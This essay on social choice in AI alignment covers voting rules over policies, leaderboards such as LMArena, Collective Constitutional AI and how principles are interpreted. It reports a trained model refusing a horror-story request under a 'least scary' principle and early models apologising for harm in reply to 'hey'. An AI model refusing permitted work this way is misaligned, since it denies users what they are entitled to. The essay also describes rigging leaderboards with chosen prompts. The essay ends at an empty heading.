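Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is a policy that each voter likes at least as much as 1/e (about 37 per cent) of all policies. This holds however many voters there are and however much they disagree. The policy is the polytope's centroid, or centre of mass. Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the polytope's volume on each side. The policies that a voter values exactly as much as the centroid form such a cut, so at least 1/e of the volume is on the side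 the voter likes less.

The guarantee can't be improved much. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and each of three voters objects to a different action. Any policy takes some action at least a third of the time, and the voter who objects to that action finds at most 4/9 of all policies no better. As the number of actions grows, this limit falls towards 1/e. (The example printed in the paper has each voter like one action instead, which doesn't reach the limit, but reversing it does.)

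A guarantee of 37 per cent is weak, because a policy can meet it and still be below the median for everyone. The centroid also doesn't depend on the voters' preferences. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the policy that maximizes the lowest share among the voters, a rule they call max-quantile. For the five voters, this rule chooses the last policy in the table, which has the chatbot toss a coin and so is exactly at the median for everyone.

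Max-quantile also ignores how many people are on each side. If 99 voters want response A to a prompt and one wants B, it gives each response half the time. It is sensitive to clones too. If B has two equivalent wordings, A's probability falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent because the extra wording changes the volumes. With ten wordings, A's probability falls to 7 per cent.

Volume is a poor measure for language. Most possible texts are gibberish, so most of the polytope consists of policies that write gibberish. Every voter would prefer any fluent chatbot to nearly all of them, so the differences people care about between chatbots would barely change their scores. Weighting the policies by how likely a language model is to produce them would help, but the result would depend on the choice of model.

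### Finding the winner

In some of these elections, the winner is hard to compute. Under plurality, the winner is the policy that is ideal for the most voters. The proof that this is hard uses pairs of voters who conflict over a single state, so no policy can be ideal for both voters in a pair. Finding the winner then means finding the largest group of voters with no conflicts between them, which is a well-known hard problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy that is ideal for much more than 1/√n as many voters as the winner, where n is the total number of voters.

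Approval voting is also NP-hard when α is above 7/8. It is easy when α is below 1/e, because some policy then has everyone's approval. The complexity of Borda count is still an open question, but the max-quantile policy always gets at least 1/e of the highest Borda score, because it gives each voter a share of at least 1/e and no share can exceed one.

In practice, standard optimization software solved problems of moderate size. Alamdari and colleagues simulated five warehouses, each of which could be normal, at risk or in the middle of an incident, giving 243 possible states. An inspector could visit one warehouse at a time or none, so there were six actions and about 10^189 policies that never choose at random. The software took less than ten minutes for each rule.

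In one version, five voters each cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.019 for max-quantile, 0.023 for Borda count, 0.286 for a rule that helps the worst-off voter first and 0.439 for the utilitarian rule, which adds up rewards. In another version, ten voters each cared about a random set of warehouses, and the index was 0.063 for max-quantile, 0.103 for Borda count and 0.202 for the utilitarian rule.

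The comparison puts the utilitarian rule at a disadvantage. The researchers multiplied each voter's losses by a random scale, then removed the scales before measuring inequality. One voter's scale could be up to 20 times another's in the five-voter version and up to 40 times in the ten-voter version. If the scales reflected real differences in stakes, the utilitarian rule was right to favour voters with more at stake. If they were arbitrary, the obvious remedy is to rescale everyone's rewards before adding them, but the experiment didn't include a rule that does this.

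The warehouses were also a small world with known probabilities. The computer had every voter's reward for every action in every state, so nobody filled in a ballot. Alamdari and colleagues say that the method needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of voters, states and actions, and a chatbot has far more contexts than that.

### When a policy vote splits into prompt votes

A definition that Halpern and colleagues use for comparing policies is much easier to apply to language models. Draw a prompt x from a distribution D, have both policies respond, and ask a random person which response is better. The average win rate of policy π over policy π′ is

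P(π ≻ π′) = Σ D(x) Pₓ(π ≻ π′), summing over every prompt x,

where Pₓ is the win rate at prompt x. The group prefers π if this is above one half. Nash learning from human feedback, which leads to a maximal lottery when there is only one prompt, looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent.

If a policy can respond to each prompt independently, this vote on whole policies is equivalent to a separate vote on each prompt. A policy's strongest opponent gives the strongest reply against it at every prompt. No policy can guarantee more than half the vote against such a reply, so it can guarantee half overall only by guaranteeing half at every prompt. The solution is therefore a maximal lottery at each prompt, regardless of how common the prompts are, as long as each sometimes occurs.

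For the five voters, answering every prompt beats declining every prompt in nine of the 15 voter-prompt pairs, a win rate of 60 per cent. Yet three of the five voters prefer declining overall. A vote on the two policies would ask each voter which is better overall and count the voters. The win rate counts voter-prompt pairs instead, so it doesn't show that most voters prefer declining.

A real language model can't respond to each prompt independently, because the same parameters produce all its responses. The frequencies of prompts in D can therefore decide which model wins, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a model must be either brief on every prompt or detailed on every prompt. On coding prompts, 70 per cent of people prefer the brief answer, and on medical prompts, 80 per cent prefer the detailed one. The brief model wins if coding makes up more than 60 per cent of the prompts,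 and the detailed model wins if it makes up less.

### Impact space

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe policies that share parameters by what they do for the voters. In their model, a query is a context with two possible responses, and α is the difference between the responses' features. Voter n has weights θₙ, so the first response is worth ⟨θₙ, α⟩ more to that voter than the second. If the model gives the first response with probability p, its impact is

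ψ = the average of α(p − ½) over all queries.

A voter's welfare, compared with tossing a coin on every query, is ⟨θₙ, ψ⟩.

Suppose two queries are equally common. The two possible responses to the first differ by two units of caution, and those to the second differ by two units of detail. A model that gives the more cautious response 90 per cent of the time and the more detailed one 30 per cent of the time has an impact of (0.4, −0.2), which is the average change in caution and detail compared with choosing by coin toss. A voter with weights of 3 for caution and 1 for detail gains 1.0 from this model, while a voter with weights of −1 and 2 loses 0.8.

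The impact has one number per feature, regardless of the number of queries, and those numbers are enough to calculate each voter's welfare. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the shape can be produced by a single setting of the model's parameters, and that those on its edge can be approximated as closely as desired. Organizers can therefore choose the effects they want and work back to a model.

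They can also set a minimum for each voter's welfare, which voting separately on each prompt could not guarantee. One possible minimum is that nobody does worse than with coin tosses. For the five voters with three prompts, though, the only policy that meets this minimum is to toss a coin on each prompt.

### Why lying doesn't help

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voters gain nothing by misreporting their weights if the organizers reduce each voter's weights to a vote for one response on each query, and an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. A voter's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and in each term the voter controls only their own vote. Voting honestly makes every term as large as possible, so it also maximizes the sum.

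This protects only against people who act alone. In the earlier example with ballots of 110, 101 and 011, each voter loses on the prompt they care about most. The first voter can offer to vote against answering prompt 2 if the second votes against answering prompt 3. Both then win on the prompt they care about most, and the third voter loses on all three.

The proof also requires that each query have only two possible responses and that voters have separable preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues further assume that the organizers know how common each query is.

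In this framework, standard training on human comparisons works like a lottery over annotators. If each query is as common in training as in use, the model has the same average impact as picking a random annotator for each query and following that person's choice. This assumes that the model samples responses using the fitted probabilities. Stronger optimization breaks the equivalence and can nearly eliminate a minority's preferred response.

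Standard training is strategyproof only if people always choose the response they prefer. If their choices vary and the trainers treat consistency as a sign of strong preference, people can benefit from exaggerating. For example, someone who would honestly choose a response 60 per cent of the time does better by choosing it every time.

To see how much total welfare is lost by requiring strategyproofness, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to four sets of real choices. They then compared a random dictatorship, in which each voter has an equal chance of deciding a query, with the model that maximizes total welfare. The average majority size below comes from the margins they report.

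| Choices about | Average majority (per cent) | Welfare lost (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 83 | 15.7 |
| Chatbot responses | 80 | 26.0 |
| Recipients of donated food | 76 | 31.0 |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 70.5 | 41.8 |

The loss comes from letting the minority decide some of the time, so it is smaller where people agree more. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof, and it would lose nothing if everyone cared equally about each query. In the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare, but that requires a small group with strong preferences opposed by a large majority with weak ones. None of the four datasets seemed to have this pattern.

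Three of the four datasets also have average majorities above three quarters, which rules out Anscombe's paradox if every query counts equally. For chatbot responses, a vote on each query and a vote on the whole policy may therefore conflict less than the theory allows. But the majorities come from fitted weights, not directly from people's choices. The fitted weights predicted 74.5 per cent of new choices correctly on the chatbot data but only 60 per cent on the car dilemmas, so the table's row for the car dilemmas is not very reliable.

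The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Maximizing total welfare, standard training and random dictatorship would each have left some of them worse off than coin tosses. Setting a minimum for everyone's welfare removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

### People who discount the future differently

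A policy for an AI agent may run for months, and people differ in how much they care about later results. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that these differences alone can make a reasonable group act against its own plans.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to one objective, which values each day half as much as the day before. A day of work is worth 0.3 to another, which values each day 90 per cent as much as the day before. The two objectives could belong to two people who share the agent. Adding up their values gives:

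| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that any way of combining the two objectives that depends only on the current state has this problem. The proof assumes that individuals and the group both weigh risks consistently, that the group's plans for tomorrow match what it will want tomorrow, and that the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. Under these conditions, the group's value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. If two futures are equally good for the first person but not for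 the second, only the second person's preference can decide between them, so the group must discount the future at that person's rate. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the group must also use the first person's rate, which is impossible if the rates differ.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each day, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount rate. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Starting work is then worth 2.70 and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

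But this gives the patient person more and more control. After ten days, the other person's weight is only 0.3 per cent of the patient person's. The approach also ties everyone to their first-day preferences, even if those have since changed. Pitis suggests gradually moving the weights back towards current preferences. In a version where preferences change over the first ten days, one such schedule lets new preferences take over while still giving the first day's planner 3.16 of a possible 3.20. The schedule is a compromise, because no rule can both treat every generation equally and always adopt a change that helps some people and harms nobody. People voting on a long-running policy therefore have to decide how long the result will bind later voters.

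### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards for language models are the closest existing thing to a vote on whole policies. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the better one. The site combines millions of these votes into a ranking. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar service run by the French government. The service's leaderboard has been public since November 2025 and scores each language model with the Bradley-Terry model.

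The alternatives on a leaderboard are models, which are complete policies, and there are few enough to list. But each ballot compares two responses to one prompt, so the leaderboard ranks models by something close to their average win rates. If the five voters each tried all three prompts on a model that always answers and a model that always declines, the model that always answers would lead with 60 per cent of the votes.

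The voters also write the prompts, so whoever writes the most prompts has the most influence over what the ranking measures. *compar:IA* acknowledges that its results depend on the mix of prompts, who visits and who chooses to take part, and describes the rankings as indicative.

These effects are large. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that LMArena rankings differ substantially between prompt categories, especially in mathematics and data processing. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) analysed about 140,000 votes and found that one model rises from third place to first on highly specific prompts. It also found that many differences between models are too small to be statistically meaningful, so some changes in rank between categories may be noise.

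People can exploit this by adding prompts chosen to favour a particular model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding up to 10,000 such prompts, about a tenth of the total, raised models by as many as 15 places. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th, and as few as 500 extra prompts could change a ranking. An operator might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content still raised models by up to 14 places. The proof that honest voting is best doesn't cover this tactic, because it assumes the queries are fixed.

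Separate leaderboards for different uses would reduce the problem but need far more votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates that a stable ranking for SQL, a database language, takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and that the site would have to collect about a million votes in total to get that many. The paper instead trains a language model to predict a leaderboard for any prompt. Averaging the predictions over one person's past prompts gives a ranking weighted by how that person uses a chatbot. This is a sensible way to choose a model for one person, but for a shared model, someone still has to decide how much each person's prompts should count.

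### Stakes across prompts

How often people type a prompt is a poor guide to how much the answer matters. Suppose one model gives a much better answer about chest pain, worth 100 units to the user, and another writes two slightly better birthday poems, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall. Nobody disagrees in this example, so no voting rule can fix the problem.

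*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) generalizes this result. No training method that uses only choices between responses can always find the feasible model people like best, because the same choices fit a person who cares mainly about the chest pain and a person who cares mainly about the poems. This difference matters because improving a model on some prompts can make it worse on others. If trainers could improve each response separately, they could take the better answer to every prompt without knowing which prompts people care about most.

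The paper looked for such trade-offs in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 test comparisons fell during training, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it started. A higher loss means the model fits the recorded choice less well, but it doesn't prove that people would like its responses less. Still, training improved the fit for some prompts while worsening it for others, though nobody had decided which prompts should matter more.

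The Bradley-Terry model does not fully get round this, because its fitted gaps reflect how consistently people choose, which depends on how easy the comparison is as well as how much it matters. If someone picks the better medical answer 99 per cent of the time and the better poem 62 per cent of the time, the fitted gaps are 4.6 and 0.5, which would suggest that the medical answer matters about nine times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on gaps like these when they add up welfare. But people can be nearly unanimous about a spelling mistake and undecided between two treatments, although the choice of treatment matters far more. Asking people directly how much each prompt matters would be better, if they answered honestly.

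Even voters who know exactly what matters to them can't inspect a whole policy. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that for a stable personal ranking, each person would have to compare dozens of models on hundreds of their own prompts. Even that would miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice on one prompt in 10,000, a voter who tries 300 prompts has a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. If the model handles ten million prompts a day, it will give such advice about a thousand times a day.

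## Can people vote on principles instead?

Voting theory needs a short list of alternatives that every voter can see and understand. Nobody can read a whole policy, but most people can read a list of principles such as "be honest" or "don't help with crimes", so voting on principles meets much of this need. After the vote, an executor, which may be a person or a system, has to decide what the winning principles require in each case, such as when a landlord asks for an eviction letter. The vote determines less of the result when the executor has more freedom.

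### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known vote on principles took place in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in detail. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the organizers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, they had received too many statements that made no sense.

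Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements. The 1,002 participants then wrote 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training on principles can't meet, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

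To select the winners, software first sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how similarly they had voted. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = the product, over the groups g, of the estimated chance that a member of g agrees with s.

A statement scores 0.81 if 90 per cent of each group supports it, and 0.59 if 99 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other do. The lowest score among the accepted statements was 0.723, so every accepted statement had the estimated support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group. The groups count equally whatever their size, so a small group can block something that nearly everyone else wants. But this protects a minority only if the software recognizes it as a group, so people who dissent within one of the two groups get no special protection.

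The votes determined the order of the statements, but the organizers decided how many to use. Anthropic's constitution, the 58 principles it was using to train Claude, contained 95 distinct ideas by the organizers' count, so they went down the public's list until they had 95 ideas too. They then merged similar statements and reworded the results as 75 instructions, without putting the new text to a vote. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

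Anthropic then used Constitutional AI to train a model on the list. A second model, the grader, compared the responses in place of human judges. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic explanation that the grader uses only one principle from the list for each comparison. If every principle is equally likely to come up, an idea's influence depends on how many principles express it. The grader should favor truth, honesty or accuracy under at least six of the 75 principles, and creativity under only one.

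That is one reason merging duplicates mattered. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its own account of the project, Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice.

### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's own. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The evidence on harmlessness is unclear. Huang and colleagues report a gap equivalent to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, but they describe what the score measures differently in their table and their text, and Anthropic reported no significant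 difference.

The clearest effect was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at matching the survey answers of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

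Individual answers differed more visibly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model responded that it had no view. But the public's model also refused a user's request for a very scary story about death. One of its principles was "Choose the response that is least scary." The people who voted for that idea probably didn't consider users who enjoy horror stories.

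Neither account measures how closely the models follow their constitutions. Anthropic also used the same prompts to train both models, and now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to any of the prompts. For example, a principle about disability can have little effect on training if no prompt involves disability.

Decisions that nobody voted on had large effects too. Early versions of both models were so skewed toward harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The developers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. They had to choose that weight themselves, since nobody had voted on how to balance harmlessness against helpfulness.

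### Agreement on the easy part

Huang and colleagues found little polarization and take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. The median statement had a polarization index of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. If nobody passes, an index of 0.25 means that 87.5 per cent voted one way and 12.5 per cent the other.

Some of this agreement comes from vague wording. The final list includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone could object to these, because they leave open what is good, worthwhile or acceptable. A rule that rewards agreement across groups tends to favour vague statements over specific ones that somebody might reject.

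The two groups did disagree about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and about whether it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The organizers had written both statements themselves to cover a range of opinion. Neither reached the cut-off, so the constitution leaves them out. But the model still has to respond when a user asks whether a town should be allowed to demolish a house to build a hospital, so leaving out the disputed principles left that question to the executor.

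### Why the winners can conflict

People who agree with a principle don't say which other principles it should override. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes one principle that favours the most helpful response and another that favours the response least likely to give information without high confidence in it. When someone describes a rash and asks what it could be, the first supports listing likely causes and the second supports saying very little. One person can agree with both, so this conflict would arise even with a single voter. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs "up to the model".

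Counting votes on each statement separately can also produce conflicts, as in the discursive dilemma. Suppose people vote separately on whether a chatbot should be concise, present all sides, recommend other sources, acknowledge more than one correct answer, admit its flaws, identify itself as an AI and say that it has no definite answers. Everyone thinks that a reply can do any six of these but not all seven, and each person votes against the one they value least. If a seventh of each opinion group rejects each statement, every statement has 6/7 support in both groups. Each then scores 0.73 and is included, although every voter thinks that no reply can follow all seven. Anthropic's list contains a version of each statement.

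There is no evidence that the real voters thought this way, and the first kind of conflict is probably much more common. Voting on complete lists would avoid the second kind, but 275 statements produce far too many possible lists. It would not remove the first kind, because each voter's favourite list would still contain the conflict between helpfulness and caution.

### Public input since 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask them to vote on the Model Spec's principles.

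OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time and disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement rate is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the text.

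OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the automatic ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company says changes to rules higher in the document's hierarchy are less likely to succeed. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. So people voted on responses, but nobody outside OpenAI voted on a principle or an amendment.

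Other OpenAI pages describe the same kind of role for the public. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among OpenAI's "public feedback mechanisms". A company can take feedback seriously and still disregard it, unlike the result of a binding vote.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website, criticises Claude's more recent constitution for putting Anthropic at the top of a hierarchy, above users and the businesses that build on Claude, and for treating corporate judgement as the source of authority. More consultation wouldn't fully answer this objection, because Anthropic would still decide what to do with the results.

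### The same principles with a different executor

A company that did hold a binding vote on principles would still need someone or something to apply them. Researchers can test how much the results depend on this step by keeping a list of principles fixed and changing how they apply it.

The lists in these experiments come from a method that runs Constitutional AI backwards. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from people's choices between responses and look for up to n principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. A model reads each comparison and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how often each remaining principle favors the response the person chose, and discards the weak ones. Findeis and colleagues describe the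 result as a "lossy" and non-unique summary of the choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to include people's written reasons for their choices and the general values they report.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) uses two steps to choose between two responses based on a set of principles. First, a model goes through the principles one at a time and records whether each favours the first response, favours the second or doesn't apply. Then an executor turns that list into a decision. One executor is a language-model judge that reads the whole list and both responses, then picks a response. Another takes a majority vote among the principles that apply. A third, priority voting, follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on earlier data.

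They ran this with six models on three collections of human choices, using lists of 30 principles, and tested the executors on new comparisons. They also tried refined principles. For these, a model discarded weak candidates early and rewrote middling ones after seeing examples where they had succeeded and failed. The table gives averages in per cent:

| Executor | Matches human choice, original principles | Matches human choice, refined principles | Agrees with judge, original principles | Agrees with judge, refined principles |
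|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority voting | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |

With the original principles, the judge agrees with the majority vote on 73 per cent of comparisons. Random guessing would match the majority half the time, so this is only about midway between chance and full agreement.

Whenever the judge and the majority disagree, exactly one of them matches the human choice. Given accuracies of 64.5 per cent for the judge and 60.7 per cent for the majority, the judge must match it in about 57 per cent of disagreements, so it isn't simply correcting the majority's mistakes. With refined principles, the judge's share falls to 52 per cent. The choice of executor then hardly affects accuracy but still changes more than a fifth of the decisions.

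Even an excellent list would make many errors, because annotators agree with one another on only 63 to 77 per cent of comparisons in the survey that Peters quotes. An accuracy of 65 per cent, when guessing would achieve 50, is therefore not as low as it sounds. A more serious problem is that very different lists can do equally well. On one dataset, a list from DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7 per cent of choices and a list from GPT-4o mini matched 66.0 per cent. The first stressed relationships and staying in character, while the second included advice on cash flow and regular maintenance. We can't tell from accuracy alone which list, if either, describes what people care about.

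### The same principle with a different model

Before an executor can combine the principles, a model has to decide what each one implies. Clifford and colleagues gave different models the same principle and two responses. When both models marked the principle as applicable, they chose the same response 72 per cent of the time for original principles and 73 per cent for refined ones. When a single model repeated the task, its choices matched 81 per cent of the time. So some of the disagreement is noise, but the models also seem to interpret the wording differently.

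The weaker models account for much of the gap. Among DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, agreement on refined principles averages about 80 per cent, almost the same as the average model's agreement with itself. The best models now available are well ahead of all six and may interpret principles more consistently. But they could still agree on an interpretation that voters didn't have in mind, particularly if they had learned from similar data.

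An executor's own preferences can also keep it from following the principles. Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human choices, so that the worse response counted as the better one, and extracted principles from the result. GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the reversed choices without the principles and 66 per cent with them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same principles, did no better than chance. The GPT-4o result is good evidence that written principles can change a capable model's choices, even against its habits. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows that the same principles may have little effect on a model that can't or won't follow them.

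### Conflict and silence

Executors have the most freedom when the principles don't settle which response is better. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom discretion and distinguish three situations. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one of two responses and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different responses. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response.

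They had GPT-4o apply each of the 21 statements that the organizers of Collective Constitutional AI had written to pairs of responses from two public datasets about harmful content. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In some of the remaining pairs the principles agreed, and in the others they gave GPT-4o no guidance.

Even when the principles agreed on the better response, human annotators chose the other one in 29 per cent of cases in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the annotators had never seen these 21 statements and may have had good reasons that the list omits. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, but its own judgments had also determined which response each principle favoured, so this figure mostly reflects its consistency with itself. Claude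 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9 per cent of cases in the first dataset and 7 per cent in the second.

Judges have discretion too, as Buyl and colleagues point out, but they usually explain their decisions, and higher courts can correct them. A label recording only that the first response is better doesn't show which principle prevailed. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a similar argument from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and proposes that AI systems or their trainers record why one principle overrode another. Such a record would make the discretion visible but wouldn't remove it.

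Razeghi adds that tests on fixed pairs of responses miss part of the problem. A deployed model can also settle a conflict between principles by asking a question, refusing or giving a partial answer, and a test that offers only two responses can't show how often it would do any of these.

### Would more detailed principles help?

More detailed principles take away some of the judge's discretion. For example, "Choose the response that is least scary, unless the user asks for something scary" would have allowed the horror story. Refining principles in roughly this way raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote from 73 to 78 per cent.

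Refining principles also leaves new room for judgement. Many refined principles contain exceptions, such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", and someone has to decide when detail becomes excessive. In the experiment, the models agreed on whether a principle applied at all in 81 per cent of cases after refinement, down from 83 per cent. Clifford and colleagues attribute most of that drop to the weakest model, which apparently struggled with the more complex wording.

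Adding principles has a different drawback. Buyl and colleagues observe that it reduces silence but is likely to increase conflict, while making principles narrower does the reverse. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each principle applies to a tenth of all pairs, and is then equally likely to favour either response, independently of the others:

| Principles | Silence (per cent) | Consensus (per cent) | Conflict (per cent) |
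|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 37 | 4 |
| 21 | 11 | 46 | 43 |
| 75 | 0 | 4 | 96 |

Real principles often support the same choice, which is why the 21 statements conflicted in at most a fifth of pairs rather than 43 per cent. But consensus can't keep growing as a list gets longer unless the new principles mostly repeat the old ones.

Written exceptions cannot easily replace weighing either. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart that checks principles one at a time, and always reaches the same decision as a majority vote among 29 of them, needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endings. That is too many for anyone to read, let alone vote on. The flowchart can select the first response only after 15 of the checked principles favour it, because otherwise the unchecked ones could reverse the result. Each such ending therefore covers at most 2¹⁴ of the 2²⁸ combinations of votes in which the first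 response wins, so covering them all takes at least 2¹⁴ endings.

Adding detail to principles shifts discretion from whoever applies them to whoever drafts them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that a very comprehensive constitution leaves less room for democratic contestation, because it appears to resolve questions that should remain open. Voters could in theory approve the details too, but a long document full of exceptions lacks the brevity that made principles suitable for a ballot.

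### Would a ranking help?

People could instead vote on which principles take priority. Once we know which response each principle favours, a complete ranking settles every conflict between principles, so the executor has no discretion in combining them.

The model still has discretion in the earlier step, when it judges what each principle favours. If safety ranks first, the model can still recommend the more useful response just by finding that safety doesn't apply or that both responses are equally safe. The models in Clifford's experiment disagreed about what a principle favoured in more than a quarter of cases, and under a ranking, disagreement about the top principle would lead directly to different decisions. A ranking also doesn't help when no principle favours either response.

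Strict priority is also crude. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a chatbot can answer a request for medical help with "Take an aspirin" or "See a doctor". If referring people to experts ranks above being helpful, the chatbot sends everyone with a headache to a doctor. Hardly anyone who ranked the principles that way would want this. They probably meant that expert advice matters more when the illness could be serious, but they couldn't express that in a ranking. This may explain why priority voting was less accurate than majority voting with both kinds of principle.

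Buyl and colleagues measure priorities less rigidly. They count how often an annotator sides with each principle when two conflict, then fit a weight to each principle, much as a chess rating system does with players. These weights describe an annotator's average behaviour well enough, but the weight for safety would still be the same for a headache as for a heart attack.

Voters must also agree on how to rank the principles, which brings back the problems of ordinary elections, including majority cycles. A list of 75 principles has 2,775 pairs to put in order.

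### Principles as voters

Another possibility is to treat the principles as voters and hold an election for each prompt. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a way to do this that lies between Constitutional AI and ordinary training on human comparisons. People would rank responses and justify each ranking by how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn from these data how to rate responses on each principle and how to combine the ratings into an overall score. It would then use these scores to choose a response to each new prompt.

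Voting on principles is attractive because anyone could inspect the vote. A user who received a refusal could see, for example, that six principles had supported it and two had opposed it. With refined principles, the open majority vote in Clifford's experiment was also almost as accurate as the judge, at 64.6 per cent against 65.5.

This method removes the executor's discretion over how to combine principles only if the voting rule is fixed in advance. In the version that Conitzer and colleagues propose, the system learns the rule from people's rankings, so the people who supply the rankings and the engineers who fit the model have that discretion instead. Both versions still need a model to determine each principle's vote.

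When principles vote, whoever edits the list of principles decides how many votes each idea gets. Citizens in a democracy get one vote each because they are equals, but principles have no such claim. Suppose a user has misread a contract, and the chatbot can either say so bluntly or send a warm reply that avoids the point. Anthropic's list has separate principles favouring the most respectful, the most friendly and the most courteous response. If all three support the warm reply and the principle about accuracy supports the blunt one, the warm reply wins by three votes to one. If the organizers had merged the three, as they merged many others, the vote would have been a tie.

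Weak principles can cause trouble in the same way. On data from Chatbot Arena, Clifford and colleagues found that majority voting became less accurate once the list grew beyond 20 or 30 principles, because poor principles began to outvote better ones. Giving the principles unequal weights would help, and people could vote on the weights too. But the right weights depend on the context. Creativity should count for more in a short story than in advice about a contract, so someone would again have to decide which contexts belong together.

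### Voting on the executor too

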